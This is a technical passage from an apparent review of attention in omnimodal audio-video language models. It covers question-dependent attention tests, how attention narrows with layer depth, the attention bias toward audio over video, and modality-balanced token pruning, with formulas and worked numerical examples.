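$$\phi_i = v_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_j \cos(x_i, t_j) + 1\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the attention the token receives inside its own encoder, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within a time window, and $t_j$ are the vectors of the question's words. If the highest cosines in a window range from 0 to 0.2, the second term runs only from 0.5 to 0.6, while the first covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The ranking would then mostly reflect which tokens stand out to the encoders. A threshold in the method suggests that low cosines are typical, since Zhong and colleagues treat 0.55, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.1, as the minimum for marginal relevance.

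For pictures, Su and colleagues use CLIP, a model separate from the omnimodal model. Replacing CLIP with the omnimodal model's own input vectors lowered average accuracy by about 0.5 points in the 7B model and 0.8 to 0.9 points in the 3B model. CLIP therefore seems somewhat better at identifying useful frames.

A score from a separate model such as CLIP can show whether a frame resembles the words of the question. This gives a rough estimate of where the evidence lies, independent of the language model, but it doesn't show which layers or heads, if any, read from that frame. CLIP scores each frame separately, so it can't capture relations such as "before" or "the second time". If attention and the CLIP score peak on the same chunk, the model may be matching visible content to words. If they peak on different chunks, either could be wrong, and finding out which requires an independent label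 of the answer's location.

### What a paired-question test needs

A proper test of whether attention depends on the question needs two questions about the same video whose answers lie in separate intervals. People who have not seen the attention maps should label those intervals. Among existing datasets, NExT-GQA marks the interval that supports each answer, and ST-Evidence, from *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (2026), provides time segments and object masks as evidence. The test also needs an unrelated question, such as one written for another video, to measure how much attention each interval attracts regardless of the question.

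For example, if a clip has 30 chunks and the evidence for each of two questions, A and B, occupies a three-chunk interval, attention spread evenly across the clip would give each interval 0.10 of the total.

| Question | Share of attention on interval A | Share of attention on interval B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Unrelated | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Question A gives its interval three times the even share, but the unrelated question already gives it twice as much. Question B gives more attention to interval A than to its own, which looks like a failure. Yet it doubles the attention on interval B compared with the unrelated question. The positions of the peaks would miss this effect. A difference of differences captures it:

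$$D = \left[m(A, I_A) - m(B, I_A)\right] + \left[m(B, I_B) - m(A, I_B)\right],$$

where $m(A, I_B)$ is the share that question A gives to interval B. Here $D$ is 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. If the question has no influence on the map, $D$ is zero, however strongly the map favours one interval.

A positive $D$ for a single pair can mislead, because one question may only sharpen a preference that both share. For example, if intervals A and B receive shares of 0.5 and 0.1 under question A, and 0.3 and 0.2 under question B, $D$ is 0.3 even though both maps favour interval A. This effect should average out over many pairs, as long as the questions with sharper maps do not tend to have their evidence in the more striking interval.

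Paraphrasing each question is another control, because it changes the wording but not the evidence needed to answer. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) does this for still images. Its example has two questions about one photograph, a paraphrase of each, and hand-marked regions. The same design would work for video, with marked time intervals instead of regions.

The choice of rows matters here too, because maps made from answer tokens can differ widely even when the question is unchanged. On NExT-GQA, *APPO* (2026) compares the frames that a model attends to while writing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The frames were the same in only 20.1 per cent of cases, and in 12.8 per cent they were more than 15 seconds apart. A paired test should use the question-token rows from prefill or hold the answer fixed, and it should report individual heads as well as their average.

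### Results from studies with labelled evidence

Nobody appears to have run this full test on the attention maps of an omnimodal model, but several 2026 studies include parts of it. *Efficient Frame Selection for Long Videos at Test Time* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures attention on labelled frames in Qwen3.5-2B, the model it uses to choose frames for a larger one. On Charades-STA, a benchmark of described actions with labelled times, the labelled frames received 35 per cent of the attention on the video at layer 3, 45 per cent at layer 11 and 40 per cent at layer 23. On NExT-GQA, the figures for the same layers were 23, 29 and 25 per cent.

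Wang and colleagues report no values for an unrelated question. If the labelled intervals covered a quarter of the average video, attention spread evenly across the video would score 25 per cent. This does not affect the differences between layers, because the labels are the same at every layer, but a growing preference for lively scenes could also produce those differences. To limit the effect of attention that ignores the question, Wang and colleagues score frames only from informative words, because common words such as "the" add attention that depends more on position than on content.

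The experiment by Ben-Ami and colleagues comes closest to a paired-question test, although it uses internal vectors rather than attention. From NExT-GQA, they took pairs of questions about the same video and two windows of that video, each containing the evidence for only one of the questions. Across 1,208 such sets, when the same window was paired with each question, their linear formula scored the right question higher 66.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure was 98.1 per cent on an artificial set, for which they inserted coloured objects into cooking videos and asked about their colour.

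Ben-Ami and colleagues also paired the same frames with questions taken from elsewhere. The formula's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.832 to 0.546, close to the chance level of 0.5. This is strong evidence that the model combines the question with the video by the last input position. But it doesn't show which chunks the model read from, since the information could have reached that position through earlier question tokens.

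Jin and colleagues asked models when a described event happens in a video, then blacked out frames to measure the effect on the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking the event's frames reduced the log-probability of the correct interval by about 0.2 per token more than masking the same number of other frames. They then trained models to depend more on the event's frames and tested them on videos with two labelled events, A and B, scoring the probability of A's interval each time. Masking event A should lower this probability more than masking event B when the question is about A, and less when the question is about B. In ten of eleven models, training shifted the difference between the two masking effects in opposite directions for the two questions. The exception received the question before the video. Ordinary fine-tuning for accuracy left the difference unchanged, so a model can become better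 at locating events without the question having more influence on which frames its answer depends on.

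## How attention narrows with depth

From one layer to the next, the total attention that text tokens place on a clip can rise or fall, and its distribution over the clip can widen or narrow. A lower total and a narrower distribution are easy to confuse because either can leave most of the clip with less attention. The layers below are invented examples that differ in the attention mass on the clip and in top-20% recall over chunks.

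| Layer | Attention mass on the clip | Top-20% recall over chunks | Mass on the top fifth of chunks | Mass on all other chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.216 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.080 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

After normalisation, the maps of layers B and C are equally sharp, although layer B places four times as much attention on the clip. The most attended chunks in layer C receive slightly less attention than those in layer A. Layer C's map looks far more selective only because the other chunks have lost almost all of their attention.

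### The total attention on video and audio

Tao, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *OmniZip* that attention to both video and audio tokens decreases with depth. They saw this in heatmaps of attention weights and took it as a sign that a model can do without many of these tokens, but they give no figures for the size of the decrease. The heatmaps also include attention among the video and audio tokens, which is strongest within the same time segment, so attention from the question alone may change differently with depth.

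A heatmap can also make narrowing look like a drop in total attention. Between layers A and B in the table, total attention on the clip rises from 0.30 to 0.40, but attention on four fifths of the chunks falls by nearly two thirds. Most of the heatmap would darken, and a few bright cells are easy to miss among thousands. Summing attention over all video and audio tokens is the only way to distinguish narrowing from a drop in the total.

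Two studies from 2026 report such sums for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, and their results differ in the middle layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues recorded attention from the last input position on multiple-choice questions. In most layers, this attention went mainly to the system text and the question, and the share going to video and audio fell with depth. At layer 31, the share going to video rose sharply and stayed high through the final layer. They attribute this increase to attention sinks.

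In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked a model to "describe what you see and hear" in 500 videos, half of which had a soundtrack from another video. They then averaged the attention from the words of the generated captions to the audio, video and prompt text. Audio received 40 to 50 per cent of this attention in layers 0 to 5 and almost none after that. The share for video grew steadily and reached 20 to 40 per cent in layers 15 to 30. The prompt text received 60 to 100 per cent, depending on the layer.

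These ranges are approximate, since audio cannot receive 50 per cent of the attention at a layer where text receives at least 60. By these figures, the clip's share does not fall steadily with depth, but starts at roughly 40 per cent in the first layers, drops, and then rises again to 20 to 40 per cent in layers 15 to 30.

The difference in task may explain why the same model's share of attention fades in one study and grows in the other. A model writing a caption may draw on the video for each new word, which it does not do when giving a one-letter answer. Tao and colleagues' finding may therefore hold only for short answers.

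### Narrowing over tokens

Park and colleagues measured top-20% recall over single tokens, averaged over 64 videos from WorldSense. In the 7B model, recall for both video and audio stays below 0.6 in the early layers, rises to a first peak in the middle layers, and remains fairly high to the end. The 3B model is similar, with recall below 0.6 in the early layers and peaks above 0.7 from the middle layers onward.

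Recall is easier to interpret as a ratio. If the top fifth of tokens holds a share $R$ of the attention, then a token in this group receives on average

$$\frac{R/0.2}{(1-R)/0.8} = \frac{4R}{1-R}$$

times as much as a token outside it. The ratio is 1 for even attention, 6 for a recall of 0.6 and about 9 for a recall of 0.7. An early layer with a recall just below 0.6 is therefore already far from even, at nearly three times the even value of 0.2. Park and colleagues describe the early layers as attending to a broad range of tokens, but this is true only in comparison with later layers.

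The top fifth of video tokens is also a large group, so a recall of 0.7 does not mean that the model has picked out a single moment. Park and colleagues use at most 128 frames from each WorldSense video. At 144 tokens per pair of frames, that is up to 9,216 video tokens. The top fifth is then up to about 1,840 tokens, as many as in six whole chunks.

Park and colleagues attribute the curve to a gradual exchange of information. In the early layers, text tokens take in information from the whole clip, and as their vectors come to contain more of it, their attention can single out relevant tokens. This is consistent with the fact that query vectors at layer 0 cannot yet reflect the whole question. However, recall does not measure whether tokens are relevant, so the curve would have the same shape if later layers concentrated on tokens unrelated to the question.

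The concentration of attention and its relevance can change differently with depth. Wang and colleagues found that, in Qwen3.5-2B, frames with labelled evidence received a larger share of attention at layer 11 than at layer 23. If attention in that model also narrows towards the final layers, it must narrow at least partly onto other frames.

### Narrowing over time

To study how attention is distributed over time, Liang and colleagues recorded the attention from the answer tokens to the video in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They used five question-answering benchmarks: DailyOmni, WorldSense, Video-MME, AVUT and LVOmniBench, which consists of long videos. They summed the attention weights within windows of two frames (half a chunk). Each video had at most 240 frames, and so at most 120 windows.

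| Measure | Even attention | Early layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows needed for 80% of video attention | 80% | 60–75% (layers 0–5) | 15–33% |
| Share of video attention on the top fifth of windows | 20% | 27–29% (layer 0) | 73–84% |
| Share of audio attention on the top fifth of windows | 20% | 43–46% (layer 0) | higher, no figure given |

The ranges show the variation between benchmarks. In a clip with 120 windows, 80 per cent of the video attention would be spread over 96 windows if attention were even. It is concentrated in 72 to 90 windows in layers 0 to 5, and in 18 to 40 at the last layer. By the ratio used above, an average window in the top fifth receives about one and a half times as much attention as the others at layer 0, and between 11 and 21 times as much at the last layer.

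Attention stays broadly distributed through layer 30 and begins to concentrate sharply only at layer 31, 86 per cent of the way through the model. In one example from Liang and colleagues, the eighth window of a video is indistinguishable from the others at layer 0 but stands out at layer 35.

Audio attention also narrows with depth, but it is more concentrated from the start. Liang and colleagues attribute this to a stronger early preference for certain positions in the audio.

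They also found that a small fraction of tokens receives most of the attention even in the first layer. This agrees with Park and colleagues' early recall values, although one paper calls the first layers sparse and the other calls them broad. If the windows receive nearly equal attention while individual tokens receive very unequal attention, the favoured tokens must be scattered across the whole clip.

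### Why "middle layers" and "very deep layers" can both be right

Park and colleagues conclude that attention becomes selective starting in the middle layers, while Liang and colleagues conclude that this happens only in very deep layers. Their measurements differ in several ways.

| | Park and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7B, repeated on 3B | 3B |
| Attention read from | text tokens | answer tokens |
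| Unit of concentration | single tokens | windows of one pair of frames |
| Videos | 64 from WorldSense | five benchmarks, including WorldSense |
| Start of the narrowing | middle layers | layer 31 of 0–35 |

Model size can't explain the disagreement, because the 3B model appears in both studies. The choice of benchmark probably doesn't explain it either, since Liang and colleagues found the same overall pattern on all five benchmarks.

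The unit of measurement could explain much of it. Suppose a fifth of the tokens in every window holds 70 per cent of that window's attention, and all windows receive the same total. Recall is then 0.7 over tokens but only 0.2 over windows. This could happen with a question about the clothes of someone who is in view throughout, because the text would attend to that person's tokens equally in every frame.

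A clear change in attention over tokens may barely affect attention over windows. If scores are random and independent, as in the earlier calculation, a rise in token recall from 0.6 to 0.7 increases recall over windows of 144 tokens only from about 0.24 to 0.25. Covering 80 per cent of the attention still takes roughly three quarters of the windows, which is at the upper end of the range Liang and colleagues measured in the early layers. The increase that Park and colleagues found could therefore be almost invisible in a map over windows, although the effect is probably larger in real frames, where scores are not independent.

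The pattern may also depend on which tokens' attention the researchers measure. Blocking experiments by Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that question tokens take in video and audio content in the middle layers and pass it to the last position in later layers. In that case, attention from question tokens could narrow in the middle layers while attention from answer tokens stays broad. Liang and colleagues' map would not show this selection, because answer tokens can get the selected content from the question tokens.

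The change at layer 31 is harder to attribute to the choice of rows. Suharitdamrong and colleagues used a different row, the last input position, and found a jump in video attention at the same layer of the same model.

Sinks may account for part of that change. Liang and colleagues include them in their curves, and Park and colleagues exclude only the system text. In a clip with 120 windows, a single window that holds 30 per cent of the video attention raises the share of the top fifth from 20 to 44 per cent, even if the other windows split the rest equally. For that share to reach 73 per cent, the lower end of the range at the last layer, the window would have to hold about two thirds of the video attention.

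The difference between tokens and windows seems the most likely explanation for the middle layers because it needs no further assumptions about how the model works. The published curves can't confirm this because neither study reports both measures at every layer for the same rows.

### A measurement that would settle the difference

Entropy can separate narrowing over time from narrowing within frames. Let $p_c$ be the share of video attention on window $c$, and let $H_c$ be the entropy of attention among the tokens inside that window. The entropy over all tokens is then exactly

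$$H_{\text{tokens}} = H_{\text{windows}} + \sum_c p_c H_c .$$

These are plain entropies, without the division by $\log T$ used earlier. The exponential of an entropy is an effective number: if attention is spread evenly over 50 items and the rest receive none, the effective number is 50. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product,

$$N_{\text{tokens}} = N_{\text{windows}} \times N_{\text{within}},$$

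where $N_{\text{within}}$ is the effective number of tokens inside a typical window.

Suppose the effective number of tokens falls from 5,000 (100 frames × 50 tokens per frame) to 2,500 in the middle layers. Attention could have narrowed to certain parts of each frame (100 × 25) or to certain moments (50 × 50). Token recall might rise in both cases, but only narrowing to certain moments would show clearly in the measure that Liang and colleagues use.

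To settle the disagreement, researchers could plot both factors for every layer of the 3B model on the same WorldSense videos. They would need to compute the values for each head before averaging, and plot separate curves for the question tokens, the last input position and the answer tokens, each with and without sinks.

If $N_{\text{windows}}$ stays high until layer 31 for all rows while $N_{\text{within}}$ falls earlier, that would point to the unit of measurement as the source of the disagreement. If $N_{\text{windows}}$ falls in the middle layers for question tokens only, that would point to the choice of rows. If the late drop disappears once the sinks are removed, there would be little late narrowing to explain.

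The curves would also need a baseline, because differences between token weights make some window totals slightly larger than others by chance. Shuffling the token weights across the clip and summing them again within each window shows how much concentration chance alone would produce. Only concentration above that level would count as a preference for particular moments.

### Curves from other models

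*AURA* (2026) reports the effective number of audio frames for an audio language model with layers 0 to 35, like Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The measurement uses text-to-audio attention during prefill, averaged over heads, and excludes the first audio position because it acts as an attention sink. In the spatial sound examples, the effective number falls from about 115 out of 125 frames at layer 0 to 16 at layer 35. The general audio examples show a similar trend.

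This suggests that attention from text tokens can narrow over time even without the most obvious sink. But the evidence consists of selected examples that the model answered correctly, and other sinks may remain. *AURA* gives numbers only for the first and last layers, so the narrowing could happen gradually from the middle layers or suddenly near the end.

Effective numbers, like normalised entropy, change little while attention is still broad. The value at layer 0 therefore overstates how much flatter attention is there than in the results of Liang and colleagues, who found that the top fifth of audio windows held 43 to 46 per cent. If the top fifth of 125 frames held 45 per cent of attention, spread evenly among them, and the other frames shared the rest evenly, the effective number would still be about 107.

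None of these studies reports a concentration curve for Qwen3-Omni. *Video MLLMs Are Implicitly Early In-Fusion* (2026) follows newer open models layer by layer, using 120 videos, but it plots temporal drift instead of the concentration of attention. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the drift peaks at layers 17 to 19, about halfway through the model, and falls to about a seventh of its maximum by layer 35. In the 30B version, it peaks at layers 25 to 30. These peaks do not show whether the question attends to fewer moments at those depths.

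In Gemma 4, another model in that comparison, only the layers with global attention could be compared with the curves from Qwen2.5-Omni. Gemma 4 has five sliding-window layers for every global one, and in a sliding-window layer a token can attend only to a limited number of the tokens before it. Sixteen frames already produce more visual tokens than the window can hold, so in these layers a question at the end of the input can attend only to the last part of a longer clip. Its attention there would look narrow whatever the user asked.

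## Why audio draws more attention than video

The curves of narrowing attention show audio and video separately. When both are measured on the same scale, an audio token usually receives more attention from the text than a video token, even when the question is about something visible. A chunk may therefore stand out in a combined map because someone is speaking in it rather than because it contains the answer.

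In attention heatmaps, Tao and colleagues found that audio draws more attention than video. Bright vertical bands line up with the audio tokens in every time window, while large areas of video tokens stay dark. The bands appear across layers, but the heatmaps do not show attention from the text separately or give per-token values.

### The same words as sound and as a picture

*Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* reports that in layer 2 of Qwen3-Omni-30B, text tokens place 16.2 per cent of their attention on the recording in audio prompts, 3.9 per cent on the video in video prompts, and 3.6 per cent on the image in image prompts. The median recording has 1,170 tokens, the median video 1,728 and the median image 286, so an audio token receives about six times as much attention as a video token, but only about a tenth more than an image token. The three kinds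 of prompt also came with different tasks, which could account for some of the difference.

The researchers held the content fixed by giving three models the same 40 reading passages as synthetic speech and as a picture of the printed page. Two of the models also received the passages as ordinary text. The same multiple-choice question followed each version of a passage.

| Model | Form of the passage | Tokens | Share of attention at layer 2 | Share per token |
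|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | speech | 1,170 | 10.2% | 0.0087% |
| | page | 1,080 | 4.4% | 0.0041% |
| | text | 318 | 25.9% | 0.0806% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | speech | 2,250 | 23.2% | 0.0103% |
| | page | 1,426 | 10.8% | 0.0077% |
| | text | 318 | 25.0% | 0.0780% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | speech | 1,125 | 11.7% | 0.0104% |
| | page | 1,792 | 10.6% | 0.0059% |

In both Qwen models, speech received more attention than the page for all 40 passages. The models could read the page, since they answered 29 to 32 of the 40 questions correctly from either speech or the page. Qwen3-Omni-30B gives the cleanest comparison because it uses almost the same number of tokens for both. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, speech has 58 per cent more tokens than the page and receives only about a third more attention per token.

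Text receives far more attention per token than speech or a printed page. This may be because the decoder began as a text model and speech tokens resemble text more than picture tokens do, but the experiment does not test that explanation. A printed page is also unlike most video. Because speech and the page never appear in the same prompt, the experiment can't show how a question divides its attention between sound and pictures.

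### How much of the attention to audio ignores the question

The linear formula in the same study predicts the attention among audio tokens without using the question. Its rank correlation with that attention is between 0.69 and 0.83 in seven models. The correlation measures how predictable the question-independent attention is, not what share of the total it makes up.

In Qwen3-Omni-30B, the researchers also compared the formula's ranking of the audio tokens with a ranking by the attention each token receives from the answer across all layers, which depends on the question. The rank correlation was 0.46, so a ranking fixed in advance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the second ranking. The question-independent part of the attention may be larger than that, because a linear formula misses some of it.

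The second result comes from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and 50 passages with at least three questions each. For every question, the researchers took the quarter of audio tokens that received the most attention from the last eight positions of the prompt. They compared these sets across questions about the same passage using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. The index averaged 0.71, against 0.14 for random sets of the same size. Because the sets are equal in size, this means that two questions about the same passage shared about 83 per cent of their most attended audio tokens, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

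This probably understates the influence of the question. The last positions of a prompt include the markers that open the model's turn, which are the same every time, and a few heads that follow the question closely would barely change an average. Still, the stable part is large and consists mostly of meaningful speech. In recorded talks, 15.4 per cent of all audio tokens were silent, compared with 1.8 per cent of the tenth that the formula ranked highest. Loudness, position and simple properties of the words do not explain the ranking, since the formula kept at least 95 per cent of its correlation on two speech benchmarks when all of these were held constant.

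### What makes up the ratio of audio to video

Stable preferences among audio tokens do not explain why audio as a whole receives more attention than video. Guo and colleagues studied that balance in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with both modalities in the prompt, and split it into parts. The attention mass that a query vector $q$ places on modality $m$ is

$$\text{mass}_m = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i \in m} \exp(q \cdot k_i),$$

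where $Z$ is the softmax denominator and $q$ already includes the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$. Let $c_m$ be the average key vector of the modality in this clip, and write each key vector as $k_i = c_m + \epsilon_i$. The factor $\exp(q \cdot c_m)$ is the same for every token of the modality, so it moves out of the sum:

$$\text{mass}_m = \frac{1}{Z}\,\exp(q \cdot c_m)\sum_{i \in m} \exp(q \cdot \epsilon_i).$$

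Taking logarithms and subtracting video from audio removes $Z$. Separating out the numbers of tokens, $n_a$ and $n_v$, then gives

$$\log\frac{\text{mass}_a}{\text{mass}_v} = \underbrace{q \cdot (c_a - c_v)}_{\text{averages}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{n_a}{n_v}}_{\text{counts}} + \underbrace{S_a - S_v}_{\text{spread}}, \qquad S_m = \log\!\left(\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i \in m}\exp(q \cdot \epsilon_i)\right).$$

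The spread $S_m$ is zero if all tokens of the modality have the same score and positive otherwise. A few tokens that match the query vector very well can make it large. The formula for the ratio of attention per token is the same but omits the token counts.

Suppose a clip has two audio tokens with scores of 1.5 and 0.5 and four video tokens with scores of 2, 0, −1 and −1. The average scores are 1 for audio and 0 for video, so the first term is 1. The token counts give log(2/4), or −0.693, and the spreads, 0.120 for audio and 0.825 for video, give −0.705. The three terms add up to −0.398, so audio receives exp(−0.398), or 0.67, times as much attention as video. That is 40 per cent of the attention on the clip. The average audio token still receives 1.34 times as much attention as the average video token, although the most attended token is a video token, with 48 per cent of the clip's attention.

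When the question comes at the end of the input, only $q$ changes from one question to the next. It appears in both the averages and the spread, so the question can affect either. Guo and colleagues treat the first term as a built-in preference for audio. In support, they report that at layer 3, for questions about the picture, all 645 query vectors they checked had a higher cosine similarity to the average audio key than to the average video key. But the first term is a dot product, so it also depends on the lengths of the two average keys. If the cosine is 0.3 for audio and 0.2 for video, but the average video key is twice as long, the dot product is larger for video. The cosine result therefore makes a preference for audio in the first term likely, but doesn't measure it directly.

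### Questions that need sight and questions that need sound

Guo and colleagues gave the model 30 clips, each with one question that requires the picture and one that requires the sound. For every clip, question and layer, they averaged attention over heads and compared the attention per audio token with the attention per video token. This gives 60 comparisons at each of the 28 layers.

| Layer | Attention per audio token relative to a video token (median) | Comparisons in which video leads |
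|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 of 60 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 0 of 60 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 10 of 60 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 13 of 60 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 12 of 60 |
| 14 | 2.4 | 7 of 60 |
| 19 | 2.8 | 9 of 60 |
| 27 | 2.6 | 9 of 60 |
| All 28 layers | 2.6 | 148 of 1,680 |

Video draws more attention than audio in 12.1 per cent of comparisons for questions that require the picture and 5.5 per cent for questions that require the sound, or 8.8 per cent overall. The question therefore shifts attention in the expected direction, but rarely enough to put video ahead. Each clip has both kinds of question, so differences between clips can't explain this shift.

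The 1,680 comparisons are far from independent, since they come from 30 clips and neighbouring layers tend to give similar results. Counting which modality receives more attention also doesn't measure the size of the shift, so a question that reduced audio's advantage from eightfold to twofold would not change the count. And because the comparison averages over heads, it could miss individual heads in which the question reverses the balance.

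Audio's twentyfold advantage at layer 0 cannot come from the meaning of the question, because each query vector there depends only on a single word and its position.

The total attention each modality receives also depends on how many tokens it has. In this experiment, the default of 12 frames gives 864 video tokens, and the median clip has about 1,460 audio tokens. With 2.6 times as much attention per token, audio then receives about 4.4 times as much as video in total. At the same per-token ratio, in the two-second chunks of Park and colleagues, which have 288 video and 50 audio tokens, video would receive 2.2 times as much as audio.

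Adding frames increases total attention to video relative to audio, but by less than the increase in video tokens. Guo and colleagues tested three clips with 20 frames instead of 12, which gave 67 per cent more video tokens. The ratio of attention per audio token to attention per video token grew from 4.7 to 5.6, so total attention to video rose by only 39 per cent relative to audio.

The difference between totals and per-token values only partly reconciles these results with those of Selvakumar and colleagues, who found that audio receives almost no attention after layer 5 when Qwen2.5-Omni-3B writes captions. If video received 30 per cent of the attention in a later layer, the ratio of 2.2 would still give audio about 14 per cent. The rest of the disagreement may come from the task, the model size, or the use of generated words instead of question tokens. Attention also does not guarantee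 influence, since Cascone and colleagues found that video contributes far more than audio to the words this model generates.

### Silence, noise and another soundtrack

Audio might receive more attention only because of the position of its tokens in the input. To test this, Guo and colleagues replaced the sound of the 30 clips while keeping the number of audio tokens the same. They then measured how the log ratio of video to audio attention per token changed in the middle layers. A positive change means a shift towards video.

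Silence raised the log ratio of attention on a video token to attention on an audio token by 1.83 on average, white noise by 1.60 and the soundtrack of another clip by 0.52, making the ratio 6.2, 5.0 and 1.7 times as large. Silence and noise shifted attention towards video in all 30 clips, and the wrong soundtrack did so in 29. Guo and colleagues conclude that silence and noise nearly remove audio's advantage. The effect may be even stronger, because audio's median advantage at layer 14 is only 0.89 on the same log scale, so a shift of 1.83 would put video clearly ahead.

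Position alone therefore can't explain audio's advantage in these layers, but relevance explains only a small part of it. Replacing the soundtrack with one from another clip, which is unlikely to contain the answer, reduces attention to audio by only 28 per cent as much as replacing it with silence. Most of the extra attention that real sound attracts over silence thus remains when the sound is unrelated to the picture. This agrees with the ranking of audio tokens, which is stable across questions and favours speech over silence.

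Guo and colleagues attribute the shift of 0.52 to the sound no longer matching the picture, but it could equally well occur because the sound no longer matches the question. Telling these causes apart would require swapping the soundtrack in two tests, one with a question answerable only from the picture and one with a question answerable only from the sound, and reporting the two shifts separately.

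### Distance from the question

Position still matters in the early layers. The 864 video tokens in these experiments fill only three of the usual 288-token blocks, so about 1,360 of the 1,460 audio tokens seem to come after the last video token. This would put the end of the audio, where Liang and colleagues found attention sinks, right before the question.

Guo and colleagues therefore grouped the tokens by distance from the question and compared audio with video at equal distances. Audio's advantage disappeared at layers 7 and 10, where the ratio fell from 2.1 and 1.5 to almost exactly 1. Most of the advantage remained at layers 14 and 19, where the ratio fell only from 2.4 and 2.8 to 2.1 and 2.4. The simplest explanation is that audio draws more attention mainly because of its position in the sequence in the early layers, and mainly because of its content from the middle of the model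 onward.

The order of the input weakens the matching. In a typical clip, only the 100 or so audio tokens between the video blocks are as far from the question as the video tokens are. The comparison may therefore depend largely on these tokens, or on audio and video from clips of different lengths.

Tao and colleagues placed 50 audio tokens after every 288 video tokens throughout the clip, so the sound and picture of each chunk were almost equally far from the question. Their heatmaps still showed bright bands at the audio positions. A stronger test would repeat the per-token measurements with this order, and again with the audio before the video in each chunk.

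### Why a shared ranking can still follow the task

Park and colleagues seem to find that the preference for audio varies with the question. Their pruning method ranks audio and video tokens together by the average attention they receive from the text, and removes the lowest-ranked tokens layer by layer. Among the three kinds of WorldSense question they compared, the share of audio tokens that survived was highest for recognising sounds, lower for locating the source of a sound and lowest for recognising a scene. The order was reversed for video tokens.

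These results compare tasks within each modality, while those of Guo and colleagues compare the two modalities within one question, so both can be true. Suppose a chunk enters the decoder with 35 audio and 115 video tokens, and the method keeps 75 of the 150.

| Question about | Audio tokens kept | Video tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| a sound | 30 of 35 (86%) | 45 of 115 (39%) |
| a scene | 25 of 35 (71%) | 50 of 115 (43%) |

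In this invented example, more audio is kept when the question is about a sound and more video is kept when it is about a scene, which matches what Park and colleagues found. In both rows, though, an audio token is more likely to be kept than a video token.

The chunk in the example has fewer tokens than usual because Park and colleagues keep only 70 per cent of the audio tokens and 40 per cent of the video tokens before the decoder runs. The tokens in the shared ranking have already passed this separate selection, so it is hard to infer a general preference for either modality from the final numbers.

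The three tasks also use different questions about different videos. If clips with scene questions contain less speech, their audio tokens would attract less attention regardless of the question, as the experiment with silence suggests. The paired questions of Guo and colleagues avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that the question itself shifts attention between audio and video, although the effect is modest.

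### Fixing each modality's share first

If attention mixes a general preference for audio with the relevance of particular tokens, a map or a pruning method can treat the two separately. Guo and colleagues first decide how many tokens of each modality to keep and then rank audio only against audio and video only against video. With room for $K$ tokens, the method reserves $\alpha K$ for audio and the rest for video. They set $\alpha$ to 0.30 for the 7B model and 0.32 for the 3B model after trials on about 100 separate clips. Within modality $m$, the score of token $i$ is

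$$s_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,H}\sum_{t \in Q}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{A_h(t,i)}{\sum_{j \in m} A_h(t,j)},$$

where $Q$ is the set of question tokens, $H$ the number of heads and $A_h(t,i)$ the attention weight from question token $t$ to token $i$ at head $h$. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Substituting the earlier expression for the key vectors shows what the division removes:

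$$\frac{A_h(t,i)}{\sum_{j \in m} A_h(t,j)} = \frac{\exp(q \cdot \epsilon_i)}{\sum_{j \in m}\exp(q \cdot \epsilon_j)}.$$

The division cancels both the average key vector $c_m$ and $Z$, leaving only differences between tokens of the same modality. For a single head and question token, it does not change the ranking of video tokens. It affects the final ranking only by giving each pair of head and question token equal weight in the average.

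When Guo and colleagues instead ranked audio and video tokens together and kept a quarter of them, 57.6 per cent of those kept were audio and 42.4 per cent video. They describe this as audio crowding out video, and the 7B model answered more accurately with the fixed split. But if the default 864 video tokens and median 1,460 audio tokens are typical of the benchmarks, audio made up 63 per cent of the input, and the shared ranking kept about 23 per cent of the audio tokens and 28 per cent of the video tokens. A few audio tokens with very high weights could explain why audio has the higher average attention even though a smaller share of its tokens was kept, since they would raise the average without taking many places in the ranking.

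A fixed share is also less flexible than Park and colleagues want, because a question about a melody gets the same split as one about a player's shirt. Cao and colleagues set overall budgets for sound and picture too, but they vary how much they remove from each chunk according to its relevance to the question. Another option is to change the model. According to *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), fine-tuning on matching and deliberately mismatched pairs of video and sound shifts attention towards the modality that the question asks about. The preference for audio is therefore at least partly a result of training.

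Ranking video tokens separately from audio tokens makes sense only if the order of the video tokens is meaningful without the audio. To check this, Guo and colleagues blocked the question's attention to audio. Most of the freed attention went to text, and attention to video rose only slightly. The highest-ranked video tokens remained largely the same.

Part of this result follows from the softmax. If a question token places 80 per cent of its attention on text, 15 on audio and 5 on video, blocking the audio leaves 94.1 per cent for text and 5.9 for video. The softmax divides the freed attention in proportion to the existing shares, so text receives most of it and the order of the video tokens within that row cannot change. The order can change in later layers, because the question tokens no longer contain information from the audio and their query vectors are therefore different. The stable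 ranking in those layers is the informative part of the experiment, and it suggests that the model can use the question to rank the video tokens largely without the audio.

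## Attention that follows position and not the question

Audio as a whole draws extra attention, but a few tokens, called attention sinks, can draw far more, whatever the user asks. On a map of attention by chunk, one sink can make its chunk look like the moment the question is about.

### Why softmax attention produces sinks

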